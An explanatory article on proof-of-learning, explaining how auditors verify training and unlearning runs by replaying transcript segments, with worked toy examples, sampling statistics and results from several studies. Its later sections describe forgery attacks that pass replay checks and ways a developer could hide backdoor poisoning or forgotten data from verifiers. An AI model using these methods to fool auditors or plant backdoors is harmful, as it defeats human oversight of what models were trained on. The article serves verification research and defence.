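# Verifying training and unlearning runs by replay: proof-of-learning, its attacks and its alternatives

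## What a training transcript records and what it is meant to prove

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a program adjusts step by step during training as it reads through a dataset. Someone who receives only the finished weights cannot tell from them which data was used. When a company says that it trained a model only on licensed text, or that it has since removed a patient's records from the model, others normally have to take its word. A training transcript is a record of the run detailed enough for another party to repeat parts of it, which is called replay, and compare the results with the record.

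The developer, usually called the prover in research papers, trains the model or removes data from it, and submits the evidence. The verifier, who may be a regulator or an auditor, checks that evidence. In principle the verifier could repeat the entire run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined. Practical schemes therefore re-run a small part of the run.

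### One training step, worked by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its only task is to guess a number. The dataset has eight records: A = 2, B = 4, C = 6, D = 8, E = 3, F = 5, G = 12 and H = 4. The loss measures how wrong a guess is, and here it is half the squared difference between w and the record. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which here is w minus the record. A negative gradient means raising w would lower the loss.

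Training programs rarely process the whole dataset at once. They take a small group of records, a minibatch, average the gradients over it, and move the weights a little way against that average. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who introduced replay as a check on training, give the basic step in symbols that amount to this:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

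The learning rate is a setting that controls how far each step goes.

In most large models, the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the update, also stores a running summary of earlier gradients. This optimizer state affects every later step. In the toy model it is one number, m, which starts at zero. At each step the program halves m, adds the new average gradient, and then subtracts 0.5 times m from w.

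Let w start at 0 and let the first minibatch be A and D. Their gradients are −2 and −8, which average −5, so m becomes −5 and w rises to 2.5. The second minibatch is E and F. At w = 2.5 their average gradient is −1.5, so m becomes −2.5 − 1.5 = −4 and w rises to 4.5.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes any training step, even for a model with billions of weights, as a function that takes the weights, the optimizer state and a batch of data, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state. Replay relies on this because a verifier who applies the same function to the same inputs should get the same outputs, apart from small arithmetic differences between machines.

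### Checkpoints, seeds, hashes and trees

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run, plus the optimizer state if someone needs to resume training from it. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints. After the two steps above, the toy checkpoint is the pair (4.5, −4). The steps between consecutive recorded checkpoints form a segment.

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The generator follows a fixed formula, so the same seed shuffles the dataset the same way every time, and a developer can record the shuffle by recording the seed. Such notes take little space. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system whose log entry for each small batch is 32 bytes long and holds the seed, the learning rate, the step number, a short tag for the records in the batch and a few fields for detecting corruption. A separate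 file lists the records in full.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. The checkpoint (4.5, −4) might hash to 9c1e and (4.5, −4.1) to 27b0, though real hashes are much longer. A developer who publishes a file's hash has made a commitment to that file, because the hash of a different file produced later will not match.

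A developer can use a Merkle tree to commit to many segments by publishing a single hash, called the root. For four segments with hashes h1 to h4, the developer hashes h1 and h2 together, hashes h3 and h4 together, and then hashes the two results together to get the root. To prove later that segment 3 was included, the developer supplies segment 3, h4, and the joint hash of h1 and h2. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the published one. With 1,024 segments, the developer would supply the segment and ten hashes.

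The developer must commit before the verifier says which segments to open. In *OVIG* (2026), a verification protocol for outsourced training, the developer posts the root once training has finished. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the developer post one root per epoch, or full pass through the data. It then chooses the segments to check using a number that did not exist when the developer committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

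### A transcript of four segments

The toy run goes through its eight records twice, in minibatches of two, and saves a checkpoint after every second step. Its transcript looks like this.

| Segment | Starting checkpoint (w, m) | Minibatches in order | Ending checkpoint (w, m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A D, then E F | 4.5, −4 |
| 2 | 4.5, −4 | G B, then C H | 7.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5, −0.5 | H A, then B F | 3.875, 3 |
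| 4 | 3.875, 3 | D G, then C E | 6.5, −0.625 |

The verifier receives the root, the code, the settings (here the learning rate and the rule for halving m), the seed, and either the records or their hashes. Later it also receives the rows it asks to open. To check segment 3, it restores the pair (7.5, −0.5), runs the two minibatches, and compares the result with (3.875, 3). This example can be checked by hand, but a real segment may contain hundreds of steps whose intermediate weights nobody kept.

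This is a lot to ask a developer to hand over. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumes that developers would refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings, so the verifier must work without direct access to them. Choi and colleagues instead assume that the developer trusts the verifier with everything.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

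Suppose the person whose data is in record G wants it removed from the model. The data to be removed, here G, is called the forget set, and the other seven records are the retain set.

Exact unlearning means producing the model through training that never used the forget set. The straightforward method is to retrain from scratch. In the toy run, the developer can avoid repeating segment 1, because G first appears in segment 2 and the checkpoint before it is unaffected by G. Rerunning segments 2 to 4 from that checkpoint, with G removed from its two minibatches, gives a final weight of 6.0 instead of the original 6.5.

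Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model instead of retraining it. One common method, gradient ascent, runs a training step backwards on the forget set to make the model worse at it. From w = 6.5, one such step on G with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 5.95, which is close to the retrained model's 6.0. A second step would give 5.345. The developer has to choose the number of steps, normally without a retrained model to compare against, because the method is meant to avoid retraining.

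*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares the trained model to a Lego castle made of bricks borrowed from many friends. When one friend wants the bricks back, exact unlearning is like taking the castle apart and rebuilding it without them, while approximate unlearning is like trying to pull them out with special tools and leave the castle standing.

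Because training is random, the formal definitions of unlearning compare the probability distribution of its possible outcomes with that of training on the retain set alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define exact unlearning as a procedure for which the two distributions are the same. Approximate unlearning has to bring them within some distance τ of each other, which researchers have measured both on the weights and on the model's behaviour.

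Abdullah X observes that "the model trained without the forget set" does not specify a single model until someone fixes the order of the records, their grouping and the arithmetic of each step. Removing G from the minibatch "G B", for example, leaves only B. The program can then divide B's gradient by one, as above, or still divide it by two, as if the minibatch held two records. Both are honest retraining without G, but the first gives a final weight of 6.0 and the second, which is closer to Abdullah X's own system, gives 4.9375.

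The toy run also shows why checkpoints need the optimizer state. At the third checkpoint, the weight is 3.875 both in the original run and in the retraining that ended at 6.0, a coincidence of the toy's settings. But m is 3 in the original run and 1 in the retraining, and the weights differ again in the next segment. Someone with only the weight at the third checkpoint could not tell whether the run had used G.

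### Who asks for proof

The demand for erasure has a legal basis in Europe. Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) entitles people to have an organisation erase personal data about them on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The right to erasure is among the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators.

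Erasing a row from a database is easy, but removing its influence from a model trained on it is harder. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the EDPB took the view that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. It added that an authority that finds unlawful processing can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report commissioned by the EDPB, concluded that erasure requires deleting both the data and their influence on the trained model.

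The law is unsettled on how far a developer must go to comply with an erasure request. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the law and the technology, finds that retraining is widely regarded as the most compliant method and cites legal scholars who argue that Article 17 gives people a right to it. The French regulator disagrees, holding that a developer may in principle reject a request because retraining costs too much. If the developer does not retrain, approximate methods remain, but the survey found no standard way to verify them.

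The other relevant motive is safety. Developers and policymakers would like models to lack knowledge that helps people build biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) addresses practitioners and policymakers who already rely on unlearning for safety certification. The usual benchmark is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026). A model that has lost the hazardous knowledge should do badly on these questions while keeping its general abilities. This is hard to achieve because dangerous and legitimate science share vocabulary and reasoning, and standard methods such as gradient ascent tend to damage both. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "concept bleeding".

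Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of records. A request to remove bomb-making knowledge is a different kind of demand because it doesn't specify such a set. Someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good part of chemistry, and that can't be decided from a list of training records.

### Five claims

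Evidence about a training run can support claims of very different strength. Five of them make a ladder on which to grade it:

1. These steps lead from this checkpoint to that one.
2. The listed data, and no other, drove them.
3. The released model is the end of this chain.
4. The forget set is absent from the chain.
5. The knowledge is absent from the model.

Claims 1 to 4 are about what the developer did (process claims), while claim 5 is about what the model now contains or can do (an outcome claim).

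The difference between claim 1 and claim 2 is easy to miss. In segment 2 of the toy run, the first minibatch was G and B, which average 8. Record D is also 8. If the developer listed "D, D" for that step, a replay would reach exactly the same checkpoint and confirm the entry, even though the step actually used G. Thudi and colleagues report finding substitutes that give the same result, up to a small error, for standard models and datasets.

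Claim 3 needs its own check because a developer can keep an accurate transcript for one model and release another. Liu and Sharma therefore prove two limits on cheating, one for chains that contain false steps and one for honest chains that do not include the released model.

For claim 4, the list of data must be accurate along the whole chain, and a forget set is often tiny. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who uses little compute is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few records. The chain must also include the training of any model the developer started from. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model can show an accurate transcript of the fine-tuning that contains none of the forget set, even if the original model was trained on that set many times. Jia and colleagues therefore require the starting weights either to be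 drawn at random or to come with their own transcript.

Claim 5 does not follow from the other four, because a model that never saw the forget set will still know what it teaches if the retain set teaches the same thing. Nor do the other four follow from claim 5, since a model may train on a record and retain nothing of it, as Grasshoff and colleagues note. European regulators ask for both sorts of claim. Shrishak's account of erasure, with retraining as the effective method, points to claim 4. The EDPB's test for whether a model counts as anonymous instead concerns outcomes, requiring that the chance of getting personal data out of the model, by extraction or by ordinary queries, be insignificant. Certifying that a model lacks weapons knowledge requires claim 5.

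Four kinds of evidence can support these claims. Tests of the finished model query it or try to extract information it was supposed to have lost. They bear on claim 5, and approximately unlearned models often fail them under more intensive testing. An attestation is a statement signed by a processor about which code it ran on which inputs, so the verifier has to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about it, but Liu and Sharma judge such proofs usually too slow to be practical for training. Replay needs only the transcript and enough computing power to re-run some of its segments, without special hardware or new cryptography. It directly tests claim 1 for the segments that the verifier re-runs.

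## How replay checking works and how many segments must be checked

Replay began as a way to settle who had trained a model, and Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. In an ownership dispute, the real owner of a stolen model shows a transcript to whoever must decide between the owner's claim and the thief's. In outsourced training, a company uses a transcript to check that other people's computers did the work it requested. In both cases, a cheat wants to avoid the computation that training requires. They therefore count a false transcript as a dishonest spoof only if it passes the check and takes less computation to make than training the model would.

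### What the developer logs

The developer saves the weights every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval. For every step, it logs which records were in the minibatch, the hashes of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the signature with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the transcript or claiming to have published first. The dataset can stay private until the verifier asks for particular records. Because the developer has already published their hashes, it cannot invent records at that stage to fit the weights.

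A shorter interval between checkpoints requires more storage. Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, training each on 50,000 small images for 200 epochs of 390 steps. Saving a model after every step would produce 78,000 copies, compared with 200 if it is saved once per epoch, which is already common practice.

### What the verifier does

The verifier first checks that the initial weights look random. A new network's weights are normally drawn from a known distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero. For each layer, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the recorded values and the one the developer claims to have used. Even slightly trained weights fail the test. On average, ResNet-50 failed after one step and ResNet-20 after seven, when both were still barely better than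 random guessing. Without this test, a thief could present stolen weights as a random start, train for a few more steps, and produce a transcript that passes replay.

When a developer starts from an existing model and also supplies that model's transcript, the probability that the whole chain passes is the product of the probabilities for each transcript. If each honest transcript passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes only about 90% of the time.

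Choi and colleagues consider the statistical test too loose because a dishonest developer can pick starting weights that look random but lie close to the target. They have the developer compute the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a small number it chooses, which lets it run several experiments. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of one record changes both.

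Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and, for each epoch, replays the Q segments with the largest movement. The transcript fails if any replayed result differs from the next recorded checkpoint by more than a set tolerance.

The share of the training that the verifier repeats is Q times k, divided by the number of steps in an epoch. In the ResNet runs, with ten checkpoints per epoch, k is 39, and checking one segment per epoch means repeating a tenth of the training. With one checkpoint per epoch, each segment is a whole epoch, so the verifier repeats everything. The saving therefore depends on the developer storing more checkpoints than usual. Repeating less of the training also does little to keep the data private. By the paper's formula for how much data the verifier needs to see, repeating a tenth of every epoch over 200 epochs would expose practically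 every record.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates to catch a particular way of cheating. A thief briefly trains a new model from random weights, then joins that transcript to a short, genuine one that begins at the stolen model. Every segment replays correctly except the one containing the jump between the two models. In the experiments, this jump was far larger than any update from honest training, so checking the largest update in each epoch was sure to find it. Checking the same number of steps at random, 200 out of 78,000, would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

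The paper acknowledges that a thief who knows Q can make Q large but genuine updates in every epoch, so that the verifier does not check the jump. Adding random checks or increasing Q would help. Nguyen and colleagues cite later work in which forgers produced transcripts that pass the replay check with less computation than training takes.

### How close a replay comes

An honest replay doesn't exactly reproduce the recorded weights, because hardware and software introduce small arithmetic differences. To scale this reproduction error, Jia and colleagues divided it by the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. On that scale, two independently trained models are 1 apart.

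| Model | Replaying one step | Replaying the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 0.955 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.002 | 0.815 |

Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same minibatches in the same order, gave a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one, but repeating a single step gave a nearly identical result. The paper argues that each step adds fresh noise, so the number of paths the training could have taken grows exponentially with its length. The verifier avoids this build-up by starting each replay from a recorded checkpoint. The checkpoints must be close enough together for the error in one segment to stay well below 1, and in these experiments saving once per epoch was enough.

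The tolerance must lie between the largest honest error and the distance between unrelated models. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, a plain-language account of the scheme, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) put the tolerance two orders of magnitude below that distance. They also thought that checking the one or two largest updates per epoch would be enough to detect the forgeries they had considered.

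### Running training backwards

A thief who has only the final weights might try to reconstruct a history for them by undoing the training one step at a time. For the basic training step, the equation to solve is:

old weights = new weights + learning rate × average gradient at the old weights

The old weights appear on both sides of the equation. Simple algebra solves it for the one-weight model of the previous section. That model's first step went from 0 to 2.5 on records that average 5, and solving old = 2.5 + 0.5 × (old − 5) gives 0 again. A neural network's gradient is too complicated for algebra, so the thief has to guess the old weights, compute the gradient there, see how far the equation is from balancing, and guess again. Each guess takes at least as much computing as a training step, so constructing a history as long as the real one takes at least as much computing as training.

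The thief could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. Jia and colleagues tried this on a small network for reading handwritten digits, undoing 50 steps at various learning rates and repeating each experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps, so the transcript would fail. The backward path must also end at weights that look random. Even when they trained ResNet models for only 50 steps and then undid all 50, the resulting weights failed the test for a random start.

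They state the claim about computational cost as a conjecture because they knew of no way to prove it. Even if true, it covers only forgers who work backwards by this kind of guessing. It also suits the original purposes better than it suits proving what data a model was trained on. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes as much computation as training, but a developer who wants to hide what data a model learned from may be willing to pay for a second run. Choi and colleagues therefore require a proof about training data to withstand any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more computation than the original training.

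### Why the commitment comes before the draw

The developer must commit to its record of all the segments before learning which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, if the verifier were going to check 300 of 10,000 segments, the developer could compute only those 300 honestly and make up the rest.

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the developer posts the hashes, and the verifier then uses its own secret random number to choose which segments to check. The developer sends the weights from the start and end of each chosen segment, and the verifier checks them against the hashes before retraining. Anyone else who relies on the result has to trust that the verifier did not leak its choices.

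Computing the draw from the commitment itself would remove the need for that trust, but it would let the developer repeat the draw until it misses all the false segments. The developer could change something trivial in the record, such as a comment in the code, and recompute the hash to get a new draw. If 1% of segments are false and the verifier opens 300, a draw misses them all about 5% of the time, so the developer would need about 20 attempts on average, each requiring a few hashes.

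Liu and Sharma derive each draw from a hash of the record combined with a secret key that changes after every use, and they count an abandoned run as a failed one. This method works only if the developer cannot extract the key from a program running on its own machine. The fast version of their system relies on scrambled code to prevent that.

### An unbroken chain from start to release

Replaying a segment does not verify what came before or after it. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol, as described, would let a developer commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can prevent this with little compute because it needs no replay. It compares the hash of each segment's final checkpoint with the hash of the next segment's first checkpoint, then compares the hash of the last checkpoint with that of the released model. These are copies of the same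 files, so the hashes should match exactly and no tolerance is needed.

The comparison must include the optimizer state. In the one-weight example, segment 2 ended at a weight of 7.5 with m = −0.5. A developer could start segment 3 from 7.5 with m = 3 and record the result accurately. Replaying segment 3 would then succeed, and only the comparison with the end of segment 2 would reveal the change. Liu and Sharma list swapping the optimizer state between steps as one of three ways to insert a false update, and their protocol checks for it. *OVIG* leaves attacks on the optimizer state out of scope.

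If the chain is unbroken from a random start to the released weights, any jump to weights from elsewhere must happen inside a segment. That segment will fail if the verifier replays it, so the chance of catching the jump is the chance that the verifier picks that segment.

### The chance of drawing a false segment

Let s be the share of segments that are false. In this calculation k is the number of segments the verifier draws, and no longer the number of steps between checkpoints. One random draw lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − s. If the draws are independent, all k of them land on honest segments with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of catching the cheat is

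1 − (1 − s)^k

In practice the verifier won't draw the same segment twice, which slightly raises the chance of finding a false one. If one segment out of four is false and the verifier draws two, the formula gives a 44% chance of drawing the false one, but the chance is 50% when the two segments must be different. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of detection, provided that a false segment always fails when replayed.

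| Share of false segments | 10 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/s draws, where s is the fraction of segments that are false. This number does not depend on the length of the run, so if 1% of segments are false, 300 draws work as well for a million segments as for 10,000. This makes sampling very efficient against a developer who faked a substantial part of its training.

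Replaying randomly chosen segments works badly against a single false segment, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the training that the verifier repeats. For a 95% chance of finding one false segment among 10,000, the verifier must replay 9,500. Changing the segment length does not help. If segments are ten times as long, the verifier replays only 950 of 1,000, but each takes ten times as much work.

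Drawing more segments also raises the chance of a false alarm. *OVIG* applies the same kind of calculation to honest runs, where a segment occasionally exceeds the tolerance by accident. If that happens to one honest segment in 1,000, a verifier who draws 300 segments and rejects the run after any failure will reject 26% of honest runs. Loosening the tolerance makes false alarms less likely but leaves more room for small manipulations.

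### Why a few steps matter

A single false segment matters for claims about data because a record is normally used in only one step per epoch. Choi and colleagues trained a language model for 18,000 steps, which covered slightly less than one pass through its dataset, so any given document was used in at most one step. A developer who leaves such a document off the list falsifies one segment.

A small amount of data can also have a large effect. Poisoning a language model means adding training data that makes it misbehave, often only when the input contains a certain trigger. Souly and colleagues (2025), whom Liu and Sharma cite, found that the number of samples needed to do this stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. If so, poisoned samples make up a smaller share of a longer run, and a fixed number of randomly drawn segments is less likely to include them.

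The same problem arises with unlearning. A developer could retrain honestly without the forget set, then train on it for one short segment and list other data for those steps, and every other segment would pass. Choi and colleagues check for unusual weight changes as well as replaying segments, but say that they cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when they replay 1% of updates, at levels of tampering that earlier work found sufficient for poisoning, but they spread the altered text evenly over the run. Packing the same text into fewer updates would make it harder to find. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, replay catches a cheat with 300 false updates 95% of the time, and one with a single false update 1% of the time.

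### SciCheck: sampling in practice

Nguyen and colleagues tested random replay in *SciCheck*, which is meant for scientists who need to trust each other's trained models. Before training, a scientist posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, model design and procedure. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model on part of the data under the same blueprint.

The verifier then compares statistics about the submitted run's gradients, such as how consistently they point in one direction, with those from its own run. It also replays ten randomly chosen segments of the submitted run, each 50 steps long. To set the tolerance, it replays segments of its own run, takes the largest error, and multiplies it by ten.

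The experiments covered 2,700 runs, with 1,620 in the main experiment and 1,080 in two controls that changed how the verifier trained. The models were small, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They were a simple network that classified particle-physics data, an image network that told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, here handwritten digits. Some of the simulated cheats reversed the sign of part of every gradient, some trained on corrupted data, and some skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the training and faked the record.

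The paper reports results as F1 scores, which combine the share of cheats caught with the share of rejections that were justified. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

| Model | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Particle-physics classifier | 0.966 | 0% |
| Cat and dog classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% |

*SciCheck* caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, as the formula predicts, because these cheats alter every segment and any draw will expose them. It missed only some of the runs with skipped training. When the scientist skipped 10% of training, 31% to 47% of the false runs passed, depending on the model. At 30% skipped, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50%, none did. For ten draws, the formula gives a chance of passing of at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% respectively. According to the paper, 29 draws would have caught at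 least 95% of the runs that skipped 10%.

The image network did worst, with 22 of 45 such runs passing the replay check. In 21 of them, the ten draws missed every false segment. In the other, the verifier drew a false segment, but the scientist had computed 35 of its 50 steps before stopping, and its error of 0.58 was within that model's tolerance of 0.65. A false segment can pass in this way because replays of the image network varied so much that some tolerances were as high as 0.84, on a scale where a segment with no training in it scores 1.

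The gradient statistics added little. Replay alone did as well as the full system on two of the models and slightly better on the image network. A forger can copy statistics from genuine training, and none of the statistical detectors could distinguish the copied statistics from genuine ones much better than chance.

The statistics also take up most of the verification time. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. For the 300,000-parameter particle-physics classifier, retraining took 24.8 seconds, full verification 51.6 seconds, and replaying the ten segments 0.38 seconds. The replays still depend on the reference run, because *SciCheck* uses it to set their tolerance.

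A scientist who altered one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would be caught between 1.5% and 12% of the time. The higher figure is for the image network, whose runs had only 83 segments.

The paper also describes a weakness in how it draws segments. The scientist commits one epoch at a time, learns which of its segments the verifier wants, and deletes the rest, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the total number of draws is fixed at ten, so after the tenth, the scientist knows that the verifier will not check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without being caught. On average, the last of ten random draws falls about nine-tenths of the way through the run. The experiments do not measure this risk, because the simulated cheating did not depend on which segments had been drawn.

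The detection formula holds only if the draws stay secret until the scientist has committed the whole run, which would mean keeping every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving each segment its own independent chance of being checked, so that the scientist can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. The number of checks then varies from run to run, and the scientist can never fake the rest of the training without risking a check. Liu and Sharma already use independent draws for individual updates.

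## Experiments in which false transcripts passed the check

The formula for the chance of catching a cheat by replaying randomly chosen segments assumes that a false segment fails whenever the verifier replays it. Within months of the first paper on replay, researchers produced false segments that passed. They exploited particular rules in the check, such as how the verifier sets its tolerance and picks segments.

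### Data altered to fit the record

Jia and colleagues allowed for a forger who has the training data and can alter it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) took the role of such a forger in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for similarly small changes to training images that would make a replay end near a checkpoint that no training had produced. The altered images looked the same as the originals.

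The first version of the attack had to account for one large jump to the stolen model, and it failed in the paper's own test. The replay error on ResNet-20 was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest transcript, even after the attack had used about as much computing time as honest training.

In the second version, the made-up checkpoints lay so close together that the altered data only had to keep the model's weights nearly unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, forged transcripts of 1,000 to 4,000 steps had smaller replay errors than an honest one and took less time to make than the real 78,000-step run. Shorter forgeries failed on one of the four distance measures, and longer ones took more time to make than the real run. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the attack worked only with 1,300 to 1,700 steps, though a faster variant worked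 with 1,500 to 4,000.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce both versions in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The team of eight includes all seven people who proposed the original scheme. They could not get the first version to work either, and suggested that altering an image can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates, because a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 whole numbers while one update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 continuous values. But this counts only a single image. A minibatch of 128 images contains more than 393,000 numbers, so counting alone doesn't rule out the attack.

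In tests by Fang and colleagues, the second version of the attack worked only when the checkpoints were far enough apart to justify a loose tolerance. Zhang and colleagues had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, accepted errors of up to a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues cut both the interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten, the attack failed. They objected that the verifier, not the forger, should choose the interval. This is fair, but 100 steps was already shorter than the 390 that Jia and colleagues had suggested. Saving every 10 steps would mean storing 7,800 checkpoints for this run, compared with 200 at the suggested interval.

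### A fixed tolerance

Fang and colleagues then defeated the check with a simpler method that needed no altered data and worked at any interval. They exploited the assumption that one fixed tolerance can separate arithmetic noise from cheating. A fixed tolerance limits the distance between the recorded and replayed checkpoints, but it does not depend on how far the model moved to reach them. If the model barely moves in both the recorded run and the replay, the two checkpoints will be close together whatever the data was.

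Suppose the verifier of a one-weight model sets the tolerance at 0.1. An honest segment moves the weight by 3, and the replay moves it by 2.999, a difference of 0.001. A made-up segment lists a movement of 0.05, and the replay moves the weight by 0.01. The listed movement is five times the replayed one, but the difference is only 0.04, so the segment passes.

The experiments used the same two networks and image sets as before, with five repetitions. The verifier accepted the forgeries even though it replayed every update in the transcript, because their errors were far below the tolerance of 0.008. Making the forgeries required no training and less than a fortieth of the computation of the earlier attack. Tightening the tolerance would not have helped much, because a forger can make the movements even smaller and a tighter limit starts to reject honest segments.

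This failure is worse than an unlucky draw, because every false segment passed and drawing more segments would not have exposed the forgeries. Economic arguments for replay also depend on false segments failing when checked. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* proves that checking a few stages can make cheating unprofitable, but only if each false stage has some fixed chance of failing when the verifier checks it. These forgeries had no such chance of failing under the fixed tolerance.

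### The largest updates

The original scheme also had the verifier replay only the Q largest updates in each epoch. According to Fang and colleagues, this is safe only if the sample is representative, meaning that whenever any update in the run is false, at least one update in the sample is false too. The complete run trivially meets this condition, but finding a smaller sample that does is an open problem. They argue that the size of individual updates is a poor guide because it ignores how the updates depend on each other.

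The forger also controls the size of the updates, which the verifier uses to choose which ones to replay. In tests with Q set to 5, each epoch of the forged transcripts contained five large, genuine updates, and the rest were made up. The verifier picked the five genuine updates every time. The forger needs to do only about as much real training as the verifier replays, so the attack takes less computation when the verifier replays less. Replaying a few updates chosen at random after the forger has committed to the transcript would expose the forgery, since most of the updates are false.

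### A tolerance scaled to the update

To fix the tolerance, Fang and colleagues propose shrinking it along with the movement. Let g be the recorded change in the weights over a segment and g′ the change in the replay. The segment passes only if

length of (g − g′) < α × the smaller of the lengths of g and g′

where α is a constant that the verifier chooses. They prove that for any angle there is an α that keeps the two changes within that angle of each other. Direction matters because an update that points the opposite way would make the model worse at its task.

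With α = 1, the made-up segment in the example fails because its difference of 0.04 exceeds the smaller movement of 0.01. The honest segment passes because its difference of 0.001 is below the limit of 2.999.

In tests, this rule rejected both the new forgeries with tiny updates and the earlier ones by Zhang and colleagues. Honest training can also involve small updates, so the team tested the rule on a model trained with a learning rate a hundred times lower than usual, and it passed in all five runs. According to the paper, the scaled tolerance stops every attack then known, but the reported test covers only the two that rely on tiny updates. The rule can't by itself stop an attack on the choice of segments, because the verifier never replays the false segments.

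Setting α to 1 also makes the check lenient. For a segment of normal size, the error can be almost as large as the movement, and the two directions can differ by nearly 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, the limit would be about 6 degrees. The noise in honest replays limits how low the verifier can set α. Nguyen and colleagues needed loose tolerances for their image network even though these were already scaled to the distance moved. The team tested only one way of fabricating a run and did not try forgeries designed to pass replay.

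Nobody has proved that the scaled tolerance is the best possible. Fang and colleagues show that each checkpoint has a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest updates. If the verifier also knows what forged updates look like, there is a largest tolerance that accepts no more than a given share of them. When the first tolerance is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both requirements. The proofs don't show how to calculate either one, because the noise depends on the hardware and software and researchers lack a good model of it.

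### Traces of recent data in the weights

Choi and colleagues wanted tests cheap enough to run on every segment, so that replay could be kept for suspicious ones. They found that a language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. They measure this for a piece of text d at a checkpoint W:

memorization of d at W = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In an honest run of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the average score for a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then slowly fell. The same pattern appeared in the public Pythia models and was clearer in larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

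The verifier can therefore look in each checkpoint for traces of the data supposedly used just before it, which requires running the model but not training it. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests take an estimated 1.3% as much computation as training. The team tried them on four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together | A large jump in the weights, and no trace of data from before the join |
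| Made-up checkpoints blending two models | No trace of the data listed for each segment |
| Listed data that the developer had skipped | Too many records with little or no trace |
| Extra data missing from the list | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by replay |

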